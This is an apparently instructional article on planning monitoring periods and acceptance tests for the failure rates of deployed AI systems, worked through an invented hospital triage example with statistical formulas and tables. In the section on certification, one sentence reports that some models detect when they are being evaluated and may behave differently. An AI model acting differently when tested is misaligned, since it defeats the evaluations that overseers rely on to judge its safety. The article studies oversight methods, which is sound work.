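# How long to monitor a deployed AI system before accepting its failure rate

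## The acceptance decision and its basic arithmetic

A monitoring period is a stretch of real use during which somebody counts the harmful failures of a newly deployed AI system. A regulator or customer then accepts or rejects the failure rate. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where buyers of parachutes, artillery fuzes and diesel generators have long had to judge from a limited test whether a product fails rarely enough. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that handle many separate cases and occasionally get one badly wrong.

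In an invented example, a hospital installs a certified AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The tool handles 1,000 cases a day. The hospital and its regulator regard one harmful incident per 10,000 cases as unacceptable and one per 40,000 as good. On the first day, nobody knows which of these rates, if either, the tool has.

### What certification leaves unknown

Certification rests on tests that the developer or an outside assessor runs before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such tests as valuable but limited. Most take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently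 in deployment.

A failure rate also depends on the mix of cases, and the hospital's mix may differ from the test's. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) therefore defines the conformance of an AI deployment as a failure rate under a declared mix of contexts, with a stated confidence and an expiry. According to the paper, if the declared mix is wrong, the declared and real failure rates can differ by at most the share of cases that the declaration misplaces, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates in any context. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the triage tool harms one patient in 40,000 among the kinds of patient in the test set, but one in 500 among a group that the test set lacked. If that group makes up 5% of arrivals, the overall rate is about one in 8,100, which is unacceptable even though the certificate was correct for the test's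 mix.

Testing for rare harms also takes many trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which evaluators deliberately try to provoke failures. It calculates how many trials without a failure a regulator should require if deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. The result is 915 trials for a harm that occurs once in 100 trials, and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000, the triage tool's limit. The larger number is well beyond what evaluators can comfortably run today, but a hospital with 1,000 cases a day handles that many in about three months.

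Better rules for when to stop testing help only in part. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method that lets a developer stop once an upper bound on the chance of meeting a previously unseen failure falls below a set threshold. In its simplest form, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, and inputs in real use may well be distributed differently.

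### A test with a pass mark

"Monitoring" usually means something open-ended. Rao and colleagues define it as any type of measurement after release, potentially continuous, and list how often to do it as an open question. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), Article 72 of the EU AI Act similarly requires the provider's monitoring system to collect and analyse data throughout the AI system's operational lifetime. Such monitoring can reveal problems at any time, but it doesn't set a point at which someone must decide whether to accept the failure rate.

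Before a monitoring period begins, the parties fix how much use they will observe and how many incidents they will allow. Afterwards they compare the count with the limit. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, in the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, a British handbook, distinguishes two exercises that are both called demonstration. In the first, engineers run the equipment and estimate its failure rate. In the second, they establish with a stated degree of confidence whether the equipment is better than a specified level, under a plan that customer and supplier have agreed. The monitoring period is the second kind. After a pass, the hospital continues to record incidents for as long as it uses the tool.

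A factory test samples items from a production run. The handbook calls the monitoring period a time sample, in which a few systems are observed for part of their lives to represent the rest. Thirty days of triage are therefore evidence about the following years only if the tool and its patients stay much the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says the evidence expires when the model, its data or its connected tools change.

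The limit on the failure rate is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and someone has to make it before the statistical work begins. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system only if an upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed a maximum published in advance. It treats that maximum as a normative decision, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which experts reached after decades of deliberation. The triage limit of one in 10,000 is the same kind of decision.

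### Incidents, exposure and rates

An *incident* is a failure of the deployed system that the monitoring rules require staff to count. If the triage tool ranks a patient as non-urgent and the delay harms the patient, that would be an incident. The rules must state before the first case arrives whether a wrong ranking that a nurse corrects in time also counts. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which staff count incidents, measured in cases, miles or hours. The *incident rate*, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. In the example, the unacceptable rate λ1 is 1/10,000 per case and the good rate λ0 is 1/40,000 per case.

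*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) uses definitions close to these. In its five-part SMART framework, engineers first map how the system is built and choose reliability measures, then study why it fails, model and predict its reliability, and plan tests that gather the data efficiently. The paper treats failure, time and environment as the three key elements of reliability. Instead of calendar time, Hong and colleagues prefer to count calls for an algorithm and miles driven for a self-driving car. The environment includes the training data, since a system may fail to recognise an object that was absent from that data. The paper also recommends tracking the system after release to check that it still performs as it did in development.

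A failure count means little without exposure, the amount the system was used. Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability-related cases among the 126 then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news reports, and 29 of the 72 involved deaths or injuries. These cases show that the failures matter, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because news stories rarely record exposure. Pan and colleagues show the problem more clearly using California's records of self-driving tests, which list disengagements, the occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Ranking four manufacturers by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

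### The Poisson model

Suppose that every triage case carries the same small probability λ of an incident, and that one incident makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single case then passes without incident with probability 1 − λ, and T cases in a row do so with probability (1 − λ)^T. When λ is small this is almost exactly exp(−λT), where exp is the exponential function. More generally, the number of incidents N in an exposure T follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT:

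P(N = k) = (λT)^k · exp(−λT) / k!

Setting k = 0 gives the probability of no incidents at all, exp(−λT).

The simple model assumes a constant rate, meaning that the tool is as dangerous at night as by day, and in the fourth week as in the first. It also assumes independence, meaning that incidents do not come in clusters. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this model with miles as the exposure, and switch to a version with a changing rate where developers improve the system over time. Missed reports, clusters and updates can all invalidate the simple model.

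At the unacceptable rate, the first ten days, or 10,000 cases, bring one incident on average. The chance of seeing no incidents in that time is exp(−1), or about 37%. Ten thousand clean cases are therefore not enough to clear the tool. The chance of an unacceptable tool having no incidents in 20 days is still 14%.

### The zero-incident period

The simplest plan accepts the system only if no incident occurs. Let β be the probability, fixed beforehand, that the parties will tolerate of passing a system with the unacceptable rate. The period must be long enough to bring exp(−λ1T) down to β. Taking natural logarithms of exp(−λ1T) = β gives −λ1T = ln β, and therefore

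T = ln(1/β) / λ1

For β = 5%, ln(1/β) is ln 20, or 2.9957. Dividing by 1/10,000 gives 29,957 cases, which the hospital reaches in 30 days. A tool with a failure rate above λ1 has an even smaller chance of a clean record, so any unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of one.

Because ln 20 is close to 3, the calculation can be shortened to the "rule of three". If none of n patients has had an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. The paper takes the rule from the statistician Hanley, who published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" with Lippman-Hand in 1983. For 30,000 triage cases without a failure, the rule gives 3/30,000,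 which is again the unacceptable rate.

The unacceptable rate affects the monitoring period much more than β does. Halving β from 5% to 2.5% adds ln 2/λ1, or 6,931 cases, which takes about a week. Halving the unacceptable rate to one in 20,000 doubles the whole period to 60 days. For aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours, the period required by the same formula is three billion hours without a failure.

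The required exposure is measured in cases, not days. If the tool handled 10,000 cases a day instead of 1,000, the requirement would still be 29,957 cases, but the hospital would reach it in three days. Hong and colleagues call the equivalent in testing use-rate acceleration, as when a car is driven 200 miles a day instead of 20, with all other conditions comparable. A shorter period can easily make conditions less comparable. Tuesday to Thursday, for example, includes no weekend, and the patients who arrive on a Saturday night may be the ones the tool misjudges. A hospital could therefore reasonably insist on a full week, whatever the case count.

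A zero-incident plan is also hard on developers, because a single incident is enough to reject even a good system. Plans that allow a few incidents are less likely to reject good systems, but they take longer.

### What "95% confidence" means

After 29,957 cases without a failure, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the tool's failure rate is below one in 10,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were one in 10,000 or worse, the hospital would see no failures in that many cases at most 5% of the time.

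Passing at 95% confidence does not mean that the tool is safe with 95% probability. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, compare the probability that a product passes, given that its reliability is at the rejectable level, with the probability that its reliability falls short, given that it has passed. Among 1,000 certified triage tools, suppose 900 have the unacceptable rate and 100 the good one. About 45 of the 900 and 47 of the 100 will have no incident over the monitoring period, so nearly half of the tools that pass at 95% confidence are unacceptable. With the proportions reversed, the share falls to about 1%. The probability that a passing tool is unacceptable therefore depends on what the parties had reason to believe before monitoring began, which the zero-incident formula leaves out.

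The upper limit is a cautious bound, not an estimate of the rate. Multiplying one in 10,000 by the hospital's 365,000 cases a year gives 36 or 37 incidents, while a tool at the good rate would cause about nine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to the rule of three partly because this pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire in later predictions and decisions. The regulator wants that caution in a single decision to accept or reject a tool, but the limit is a poor basis for forecasting next year's harm or choosing between two tools.

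### From factory lots to AI systems

This kind of acceptance decision was first formalized in manufacturing. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised plans for inspecting a sample of parts from a lot and accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the number of defects. The standard ISO 2859-2 still uses this principle. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) explains that the standard's plans are designed to give an unsatisfactory lot only a low probability of acceptance.

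Abraham Wald developed sequential testing at Columbia University during the Second World War. In this method, inspectors check the count as it grows and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Military buyers later wrote both fixed and sequential plans into their reliability standards. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems takes its sequential formulas from one of these, the American handbook MIL-HDBK-781A of 1996.

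Bayesian plans, which combine test results with earlier evidence, developed from the 1970s onward. Wilson and Farrow credit Easterling with proposing in 1970 to calculate each risk over the whole range of reliabilities on one side of a threshold, rather than at a single chosen value as in the classical method. In 2004 Meeker and Escobar proposed using past observations to shorten the test, and called this a reliability assurance test.

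Among AI systems, self-driving cars attracted most of the early work. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Zheng and colleagues then built assurance tests from California's disengagement records, adding a systematic way to trade the length of a test against the risks of a wrong verdict. Their statement that nobody had used statistical methods to plan such tests is too strong, given Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Pan and colleagues now extend the approach to AI agents, measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls instead of miles. They report that this is difficult in practice because operators seldom record exposure.

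## Producer's risk, consumer's risk and the fixed monitoring period

The zero-incident period protects patients from the acceptance of a bad tool, but it doesn't protect the developer from the rejection of a good one. To limit both mistakes, the parties need a *monitoring plan* with an exposure of T cases and a maximum number of incidents c. The hospital accepts the tool if it has c or fewer incidents over the T cases, and rejects it otherwise. The zero-incident period is the plan with c = 0.

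### The two risks

*Consumer's risk*, written β, is the probability that a system with exactly the unacceptable rate λ1 passes. *Producer's risk*, written α, is the probability that a system with exactly the good rate λ0 fails. The parties can calculate both before the first case arrives. The probability that a system that passed is unacceptable is a different quantity, because it also depends on evidence from before the monitoring period.

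MIL-HDBK-781A, the US Department of Defense's *Handbook for Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments* (1996), defines the consumer's risk at a single value and adds that anything worse has a smaller chance of passing. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems defines it more loosely, as the probability of accepting equipment outside the acceptable range. That probability varies with the failure rate, because a triage tool that harms one patient in 9,000 cases is harder to catch than one that harms one in 1,000. Among unacceptable tools, one that harms exactly one patient in 10,000 cases is the most likely to be accepted, so β is the highest probability of accepting an unacceptable tool. Similarly, α is the highest probability of rejecting a tool whose failure rate is λ0 or lower.

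The parties will tolerate either verdict for a tool whose rate is between λ0 and λ1. A triage tool with one incident per 20,000 cases is in this range, so the plan sets no limit on its chance of passing or failing. The two rates must differ, because otherwise a tool with that rate would have to pass at least 95% of the time and also at most 5% of the time. The ratio λ1/λ0 is the *discrimination ratio*, d. The hospital's problem is fairly easy because d is 4 in the triage example, whereas the Applied R&M Manual says that practicable plans normally have a ratio between 1.5 and 3, and often 2.

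### Working out the plan

Both risks are sums of Poisson probabilities. The consumer's risk adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c incidents at the unacceptable rate:

β = Σ (k = 0 to c) (λ1T)^k · exp(−λ1T) / k!

The producer's risk is the chance of more than c incidents at the good rate:

α = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to c) (λ0T)^k · exp(−λ0T) / k!

For c = 0 the first formula reduces to exp(−λ1T), and a logarithm gives T. For larger c the equation has no such simple solution, but statisticians have tabulated the answer as part of the chi-square distribution. The count is still c or less at the end of the period exactly when incident number c + 1 has yet to happen. Under the Poisson model, the exposure up to that incident, multiplied by 2λ, has a chi-square distribution with 2c + 2 degrees of freedom. The required exposure is therefore

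T = χ²(1 − β; 2c + 2) / (2λ1)

where χ²(1 − β; 2c + 2) is the value that such a variable stays below with probability 1 − β. For c = 2 and β = 5%, the value for six degrees of freedom is 12.592. Half of that is 6.296, and dividing by 1/10,000 gives 62,958 cases.

The triage hospital can use this table to compare plans. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5%, and the figures are calculated from the invented rates of one in 10,000 and one in 40,000.

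| Incidents allowed (c) | Cases (T) | Days | Average incidents at the unacceptable rate | Average incidents at the good rate | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,957 | 30 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 1 | 47,439 | 47 | 4.74 | 1.19 | 33% |
| 2 | 62,958 | 63 | 6.30 | 1.57 | 21% |
| 3 | 77,537 | 78 | 7.75 | 1.94 | 13% |
| 4 | 91,535 | 92 | 9.15 | 2.29 | 8% |
| 5 | 105,130 | 105 | 10.51 | 2.63 | 5% |

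Under the shortest plan, a good tool fails more than half the time. It averages 0.75 incidents in 30 days, so its chance of having none is exp(−0.75), or 47%. The length of the period depends only on the unacceptable rate, and 30 days is long enough that a good tool often has an incident too. With c = 0, a system at the good rate passes with probability β^(1/d), which here is the fourth root of 0.05. To have a 95% chance of passing, a tool would need an incident rate 1/58 of the unacceptable one, or about one incident in 584,000 cases.

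Longer plans separate the two kinds of tool better because the gap between their average counts grows in proportion to T, while the random scatter around each average grows only as the square root of T. After 30 days the averages are 3 and 0.75, and a count of one could easily come from either tool. After 105 days they are 10.5 and 2.6, and few counts are ambiguous. The first steps down the table reduce producer's risk the most. Allowing one incident instead of none adds 17 days and lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, while going from four to five adds two weeks and lowers it by three points.

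### The operating characteristic curve

The two risks describe how a plan treats two particular rates. The *operating characteristic curve* gives the acceptance probability for every rate the tool might have. Engineers draw it by putting one true rate after another into the Poisson sum for 0 to c incidents. For the shortest and longest plans above, it passes through these points:

| True incident rate | Passes 30 days, none allowed | Passes 105 days, five allowed |
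|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80,000 | 69% | over 99% |
| 1 in 40,000 (good) | 47% | 95% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% | 86% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 14% | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

With an ideal curve, every tool below a certain failure rate would pass and every tool above it would fail. The Applied R&M Manual notes that this would require observing the tool for its whole service life, by which time the result would be useless. The 105-day curve is much closer to the ideal than the 30-day curve, but a tool with a failure rate of one in 20,000 still has not much better than an even chance of passing. A developer whose tool probably falls in that middle range should know this before agreeing to the plan.

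Incidents come in whole numbers, so a plan seldom hits both target risks exactly. The manual gives the example of a published plan that aims at 10% for each risk and actually has about 13%, and it tells engineers to calculate the true figures and report them. In the triage table T can take any value, which keeps β at 5% and leaves all the rounding in the producer's risk. (Readers who turn to the manual should know that its commentary on this curve swaps α and β. In its example the two are almost equal, so the slip is easy to miss.)

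### When good and unacceptable are close together

Suppose the hospital and the developer had agreed on a good rate of one in 20,000, which is half the unacceptable rate rather than a quarter of it. The required T for each c would stay the same, because it depends only on λ1. But the producer's risk under the 105-day plan with five incidents allowed would rise from 5% to 43%.

To bring it back to 5%, the parties have to allow 22 incidents over about 314,000 cases. That is 314 days, three times as long as before. A normal approximation to the Poisson sums shows the pattern. When both risks are 5%,

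T ≈ 2.71 / (√λ1 − √λ0)²

which gives 108 days for the original good rate and 315 for the new one, close to the exact answers. For a good rate of one in 15,000 it gives about 800 days. As the two rates approach each other, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the period grows without limit.

The developer therefore needs to choose the good rate carefully. A modest rate is easier to achieve, but a fair trial then takes most of a year, and changing the model during that time means starting again. An ambitious rate shortens the period but makes rejection more likely if the tool falls short of it. The Department of Defense handbook describes the same tradeoff for equipment. A higher ratio usually means a shorter test, but the upper target must be realistically attainable.

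### Standard military and IEC plans

Military buyers rarely derive a plan from scratch. The Department of Defense handbook prints a dozen fixed-duration plans, with the length in multiples of the lowest acceptable mean time between failures, the inverse of the failure rate. For the triage tool this is 10,000 cases, or ten days, so the plans convert easily:

| Handbook plan | Discrimination ratio | Days for the triage tool | Incidents allowed | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
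|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXI-D | 3 | 11 | 0 | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| XVII-D | 3 | 43 | 2 | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| XV-D | 3 | 93 | 5 | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| XII-D | 2 | 188 | 13 | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| IX-D | 1.5 | 450 | 36 | 12.0% | 9.9% |

Plan XV-D is the closest military plan to the hospital's longest plan. Both allow five incidents, but XV-D is 12 days shorter and gives an unacceptable tool a 10% chance of passing instead of 5%. Its producer's risk is calculated for a tool with a failure rate of one in 30,000; at one in 40,000, the risk would be about 3%. The handbook lists XXI-D among its high-risk plans. That plan clears a tool after 11 days without an incident, and an unacceptable triage tool would pass a third of the time.

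The handbook describes a trial-and-error search for buyers whose needs fit none of the printed plans. Its example is equipment that must run at least 500 hours between failures, with a discrimination ratio of 2 and both risks at 20%. The engineer starts by allowing no failures. Keeping the consumer's risk at 20% then requires 800 hours of testing, at which the producer's risk is 55%. The engineer allows one more failure at a time and recalculates until the producer's risk is low enough, at five failures and 3,900 hours.

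*The Robust Classical MTBF Test* (Roltsch, 2024) shows that such plans are still in everyday use. Roltsch reports that US government testers often accept a 20% consumer's risk as a compromise between cost and risk, and he gives a table of plans with both risks near 20%. For a ratio of 3.5, the plan allows one failure in 2.994 times the required time between failures. In the triage example that is 30 days, almost exactly as long as the zero-incident period. Allowing one incident instead of none over that month raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 20% and cuts the producer's risk from 53% to 17%. When the length of the period is fixed, the parties can lower one risk only by raising the other.

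The international counterpart is *Reliability testing* (2023), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of its four types of plan is the fixed time/failure terminated test, which ends when the time runs out or the failures exceed the limit. The standard also includes algorithms for designing a plan in a spreadsheet. Unless otherwise stated, it assumes that the times between failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant, as the Poisson model does.

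US reliability guidance calls the assumption of a constant failure rate a fundamental limitation of the military test plans. Roltsch thinks this warning is misplaced for new equipment. He considers a system that deteriorates slowly over a life of 60,000 hours, with a required average of 100 hours between failures and a test lasting about 790 hours. He finds that only a narrow range of deterioration rates would let a system pass more than 20% of the time and still fall short over its whole life, and concludes that the test is robust. But the error within that range can be large. Because the test takes place early in the system's life, before it has deteriorated much, his formulas give a system that only just meets the requirement over its lifetime about a 44% chance of passing, compared with the nominal consumer's risk of 20%.

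### Exact counts and Hoeffding's bound

A regulator could also avoid the Poisson sums and use a general inequality. *Bounding the Black Box*, the 2026 proposal to certify AI systems against a published maximum failure rate, does this with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality holds for the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. It says that, except with probability β, the true average exceeds the observed one by no more than

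√(ln(1/β) / (2n))

where n is the number of observations. To certify a failure rate below δ, this margin must be no larger than δ even if the sample contains no failures at all, so n must be at least ln(1/β) / (2δ²). The exact count needs only about ln(1/β) / δ. The difference is a factor of 1/(2δ), which becomes enormous for rare failures.

For the triage tool, Hoeffding's inequality requires 5,000 times as many cases as the exact calculation. The hospital would need 150 million cases without an incident, which would take about 410 years instead of 30 days. After 30 days without an incident, the inequality gives an upper limit of one incident in 141 cases, which is too high to accept the tool. Even a tool that never harmed anyone would fail at that point, so the producer's risk would be 100%.

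The inequality is so weak here because it does not take into account that the failure rate is small. It allows for as much variation as fair coin tosses would produce, but the results of a tool that fails once in 10,000 cases hardly vary. This caution is useful when only the range of the quantity is known. It has no benefit for a count of failures, because the exact calculation also requires only that the cases be independent and have the same failure probability.

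*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a maximum failure rate of one in a billion for a car's emergency braking system, at 99% confidence. It notes that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, which helps with planning resources, but it doesn't work out the number. The formula gives 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. An exact binomial calculation requires 4.6 billion images if there are no failures, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

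For each sampled image, the paper's method estimates the probability that a small disturbance, such as glare or a scratched lens, would make the system misclassify it, and then averages these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality applies to such averages, unlike the calculation based on a simple count of failures. But the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound, a sharper inequality of the same family, also applies, and it gives the same 4.6 billion when the average is zero. The developer could also apply one random disturbance to each image and count the errors.

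The proposal also mixes units. It takes its limit of one in a billion per hour from aviation, then compares it with a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If every misclassified image counted as a failure, a probability of one in a billion per image would mean about one failure every 9,300 hours. The paper weights each type of disturbance by how often a car meets it, but does not account for the number of images.

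*Bounding the Black Box* concedes that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative" and may lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. At the failure rates the paper considers, developers who relied on these bounds would have to abandon every model.

### How large should the risks be?

The formulas don't require risks of 5%. The military plans use roughly 10%, 20% and 30%, and Roltsch's testers accept 20% because testing is expensive. Telford, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says the two probabilities should depend on the consequences of the two errors, with the smaller probability for the more serious error. The Applied R&M Manual says that plans commonly make the two probabilities equal, but that there is no mathematical reason to do so.

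One way to follow Telford's advice is to minimise the expected loss. Let A be the harm from accepting an unacceptable tool and R the harm from rejecting a good one. If the tool has one of the two rates, and each is equally probable beforehand, the expected loss from a wrong verdict is

½ · β · A + ½ · α · R

Suppose the hospital will monitor for 30 days and only has to choose c, the number of incidents it allows. If it allows none, the chance of a wrong acceptance, β, is 5% and the chance of a wrong rejection, α, is 53%. Allowing one incident changes these to 20% and 17%, and allowing two changes them to 42% and 4%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the hospital should allow one incident. The conventional plan, which allows none, is best when a wrong acceptance is between 2.4 and 9.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Above 9.5 times, the hospital should reject the system even after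 a month with no incidents.

The harm from wrongly accepting a tool depends on how much it is used afterwards. Suppose, again hypothetically, that nurses working without the tool have one incident per 20,000 cases. An unacceptable tool then adds about 18 incidents a year, and a good one prevents about nine. If a developer whose good tool was rejected can return in six months, the hospital has four or five incidents that the tool would have prevented. A bad tool that stays in use for six months adds nine, twice as many, and the hospital should allow one incident during monitoring. If the bad tool stays for a year, it adds four times as many, and the hospital should allow none. If it stays for three years, it adds 12 times as many, and 30 days of monitoring are not enough.

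They are nearly enough, however. A clean record justifies acceptance once T exceeds

ln(A/R) / (λ1 − λ0)

which for a ratio of 12 is just over 33 days. Because of the logarithm, making a wrong acceptance ten times as harmful adds only 31 days. The formula also shows the value of recording incidents after the verdict. If the hospital would notice a bad tool within months and withdraw it, A is smaller and a shorter monitoring period will do.

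The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the nurses' own incident rate may be the hardest to find. *Bounding the Black Box* lists acute clinical triage among the uses of AI that have no historical accident record from which to derive an acceptable rate. A 5% convention avoids an argument about numbers that nobody has, but it also sets the relative weight of the two harms without making it explicit. A rough estimate of A and R would let people see whether they agree with that weighting.

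Developers have a reasonable case against long periods and strict limits. If the tool is good, every hospital that waits for the verdict has incidents that the tool would have prevented. Across 20 waiting hospitals of the same size, that is one incident every two days. The name "producer's risk" is therefore misleading, since patients also lose when a good tool fails the test. This is a stronger argument against strict limits than against long periods. If a rejection adds six months to the wait, hospitals wait an average of 126 days for a good tool under the 30-day plan, because it is rejected so often, compared with 114 days under the 105-day plan.

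The public's case is that patients bear the harm and have little control over the risk. An unacceptable tool in those 20 hospitals would cause 365 extra incidents in a year among patients who had no say in the plan. Patients have no way to reduce the consumer's risk comparable to the developer's ability to reduce the producer's risk by improving the tool. A tool improved to one incident in 80,000 cases would fail the 105-day plan about once in 400 attempts.

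This favours setting the consumer's requirements first. In an example about artillery fuzes, the Applied R&M Manual has the customer state the minimum reliability and the consumer's risk, and leaves the design target and the producer's risk to the producer. Similarly, a regulator could fix the unacceptable rate and β and let the developer choose a row of the triage table. The regulator would still need some say in the choice. Every row gives an unacceptable tool the same 5% chance of passing, but the hospital can withdraw the tool after the first harmed patient if no incidents are allowed, and only after the sixth if five are allowed.

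## How earlier evidence changes the two risks

The consumer's and producer's risks describe how likely a plan is to pass or fail a tool with a given incident rate. After a tool passes, the regulator wants to know the probability that it is unacceptable, which also depends on how common unacceptable tools were to begin with. To calculate this probability, someone has to supply a *prior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible incident rate before the monitoring data arrive.

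### Three definitions of each risk

Reliability engineers have defined each risk in three ways, which Wilson and Farrow set side by side. In terms of incident rates, they are:

| Definition | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Chance that a system with exactly the unacceptable rate passes | Chance that a system with exactly the good rate fails |
| Average | Chance that a system passes, given that its rate is unacceptable or worse | Chance that a system fails, given that its rate is good or better |
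| Posterior | Chance that a system's rate is unacceptable or worse, given that it passed | Chance that a system's rate is good or better, given that it failed |

The average risks account for the fact that few systems are exactly at a threshold. Suppose that half of the unacceptable triage tools harm one patient in 10,000 and the other half harm one in 5,000. Under the 30-day plan with no incidents allowed, the first group passes 5% of the time and the second 0.25%, so the average consumer's risk is 2.6%. The average risk cannot exceed the classical risk, because a worse tool has a smaller chance of passing. A regulator who limits the classical risk therefore also limits the average risk, whatever the prior.

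The posterior risk has no such limit. *"Bayesian" Reliability Tests Made Practical* (Coppola, 1981), a report for the US Air Force, gives an extreme case. If a test passes only 5% of poor equipment, but the manufacturer makes nothing except poor equipment, then every unit the Air Force accepts is poor.

### The 30-day plan with different priors

Suppose that every triage tool has either the good or the unacceptable rate, and that half of them are unacceptable. Of 1,000 tools, about 25 of the 500 unacceptable ones and 236 of the 500 good ones get through 30 days without an incident. The hospitals accept these 261 tools, and 9.6% of them are unacceptable, although the consumer's risk is 5%.

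If only one tool in ten is unacceptable, the share of bad tools among those accepted falls to 1.2%, but the share of good tools among those rejected rises to 83% (474 good and 95 bad). This is because the 30-day plan rejects more than half of the good tools, and nine in ten tools are good.

The next table adds the earlier example in which nine in ten tools are unacceptable and repeats the calculation for the 105-day plan that allows five incidents.

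| Unacceptable before monitoring | Plan | Tools accepted | Accepted tools that are unacceptable | Rejected tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 days, none allowed | 43% | 1.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 30 days, none allowed | 26% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 90% | 30 days, none allowed | 9% | 49% | 6% |
| 10% | 105 days, five allowed | 86% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 50% | 105 days, five allowed | 50% | 5% | 5% |
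| 90% | 105 days, five allowed | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |

The last column shows the share of rejected tools that are good, which is easy to confuse with a good tool's chance of failing. Under the 30-day plan, the share in the column rises from 6% to 83% as more of the tools on the market are good, while each good tool's chance of failing stays at 53%. The 53% is the relevant figure for a developer with a good tool, and the 83% is useful to a regulator deciding what to do about a tool it has just rejected. When most rejected tools are good, a second trial makes more sense than a ban.

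The column of accepted tools gives the *acceptance probability*, the probability before monitoring starts that the system will pass. A developer can use it to decide whether a trial is worth entering. It doesn't measure how good the plan is, since a plan that accepted every tool would score 100%. As a plan gets better at separating good tools from bad ones, its acceptance probability approaches the share of good tools. In the evenly divided market, the 105-day plan has already reached that share, which is 50%.

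A hospital can also set a target for the posterior risk and calculate how long it must monitor to meet it. To reduce the chance that an accepted tool is unacceptable to 5%, it needs about 10 days without an incident if one in ten tools is unacceptable, 39 days if half are, and 69 days if nine in ten are. If one in 20 is unacceptable, the risk is already 5%, so the hospital meets the target without any monitoring.

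### Bayesian test plans in the US Air Force

The Air Force was interested in Bayesian plans mainly because they promised shorter tests. Coppola warned that they shorten testing only when the earlier data are favourable, and that a poor record can make the test longer than a classical one. The published tables of Bayesian plans included entries for accepting or rejecting equipment with no test, and Coppola considered neither desirable. He recommended a minimum test when the prior was very favourable, because a single unit can be defective even when the average unit is excellent, and a classical test when the prior was very unfavourable.

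He also matched the definition of risk to the buyer. An organisation that buys thousands of radios should use the posterior consumer's risk, which is the share of its accepted radios that are poor. For a buyer of one or two systems, he preferred the average risk. The advice for the large buyer also suits a regulator who oversees hundreds of AI tools, but the advice for the small buyer is less convincing. A hospital that buys one triage tool and sees it pass still has to decide whether to rely on it, and for that it needs the probability that this tool is unacceptable. The average risk is more useful earlier, when the hospital is choosing a plan and wants to know how often the plan would let a bad tool through.

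The producers Coppola describes also complained that each classical test is judged without regard to the results of the others. A manufacturer whose equipment passes such a test nine times in ten has only about a 66% chance of passing four in a row. A developer who took a good triage tool through the 30-day plan at four hospitals would pass all four only 5% of the time. If each hospital took the earlier results into account, the trials would get easier for a consistently good tool and harder for one with a worsening record.

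Coppola accepted only a sufficient quantity of actual test data as the basis for a prior, and excluded engineers' opinions and reliability predictions. His method also required the number of failures to vary more from unit to unit than chance alone would produce. Otherwise the data could not show how much the units really differed, and the buyer had to use a classical test. If equipment failed and the manufacturer corrected the fault, the old prior no longer applied, because the correction should have changed the equipment. A classical retest then supplied the new prior.

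His prior describes a population of similar units, from which the buyer draws one. The same mathematics works when the prior is based on the tested system's own earlier record, as in the self-driving study below. In the triage example, a population prior would come from the results of other certified triage tools, and an individual prior would come from this tool's record at another hospital.

### Calculating the posterior risks

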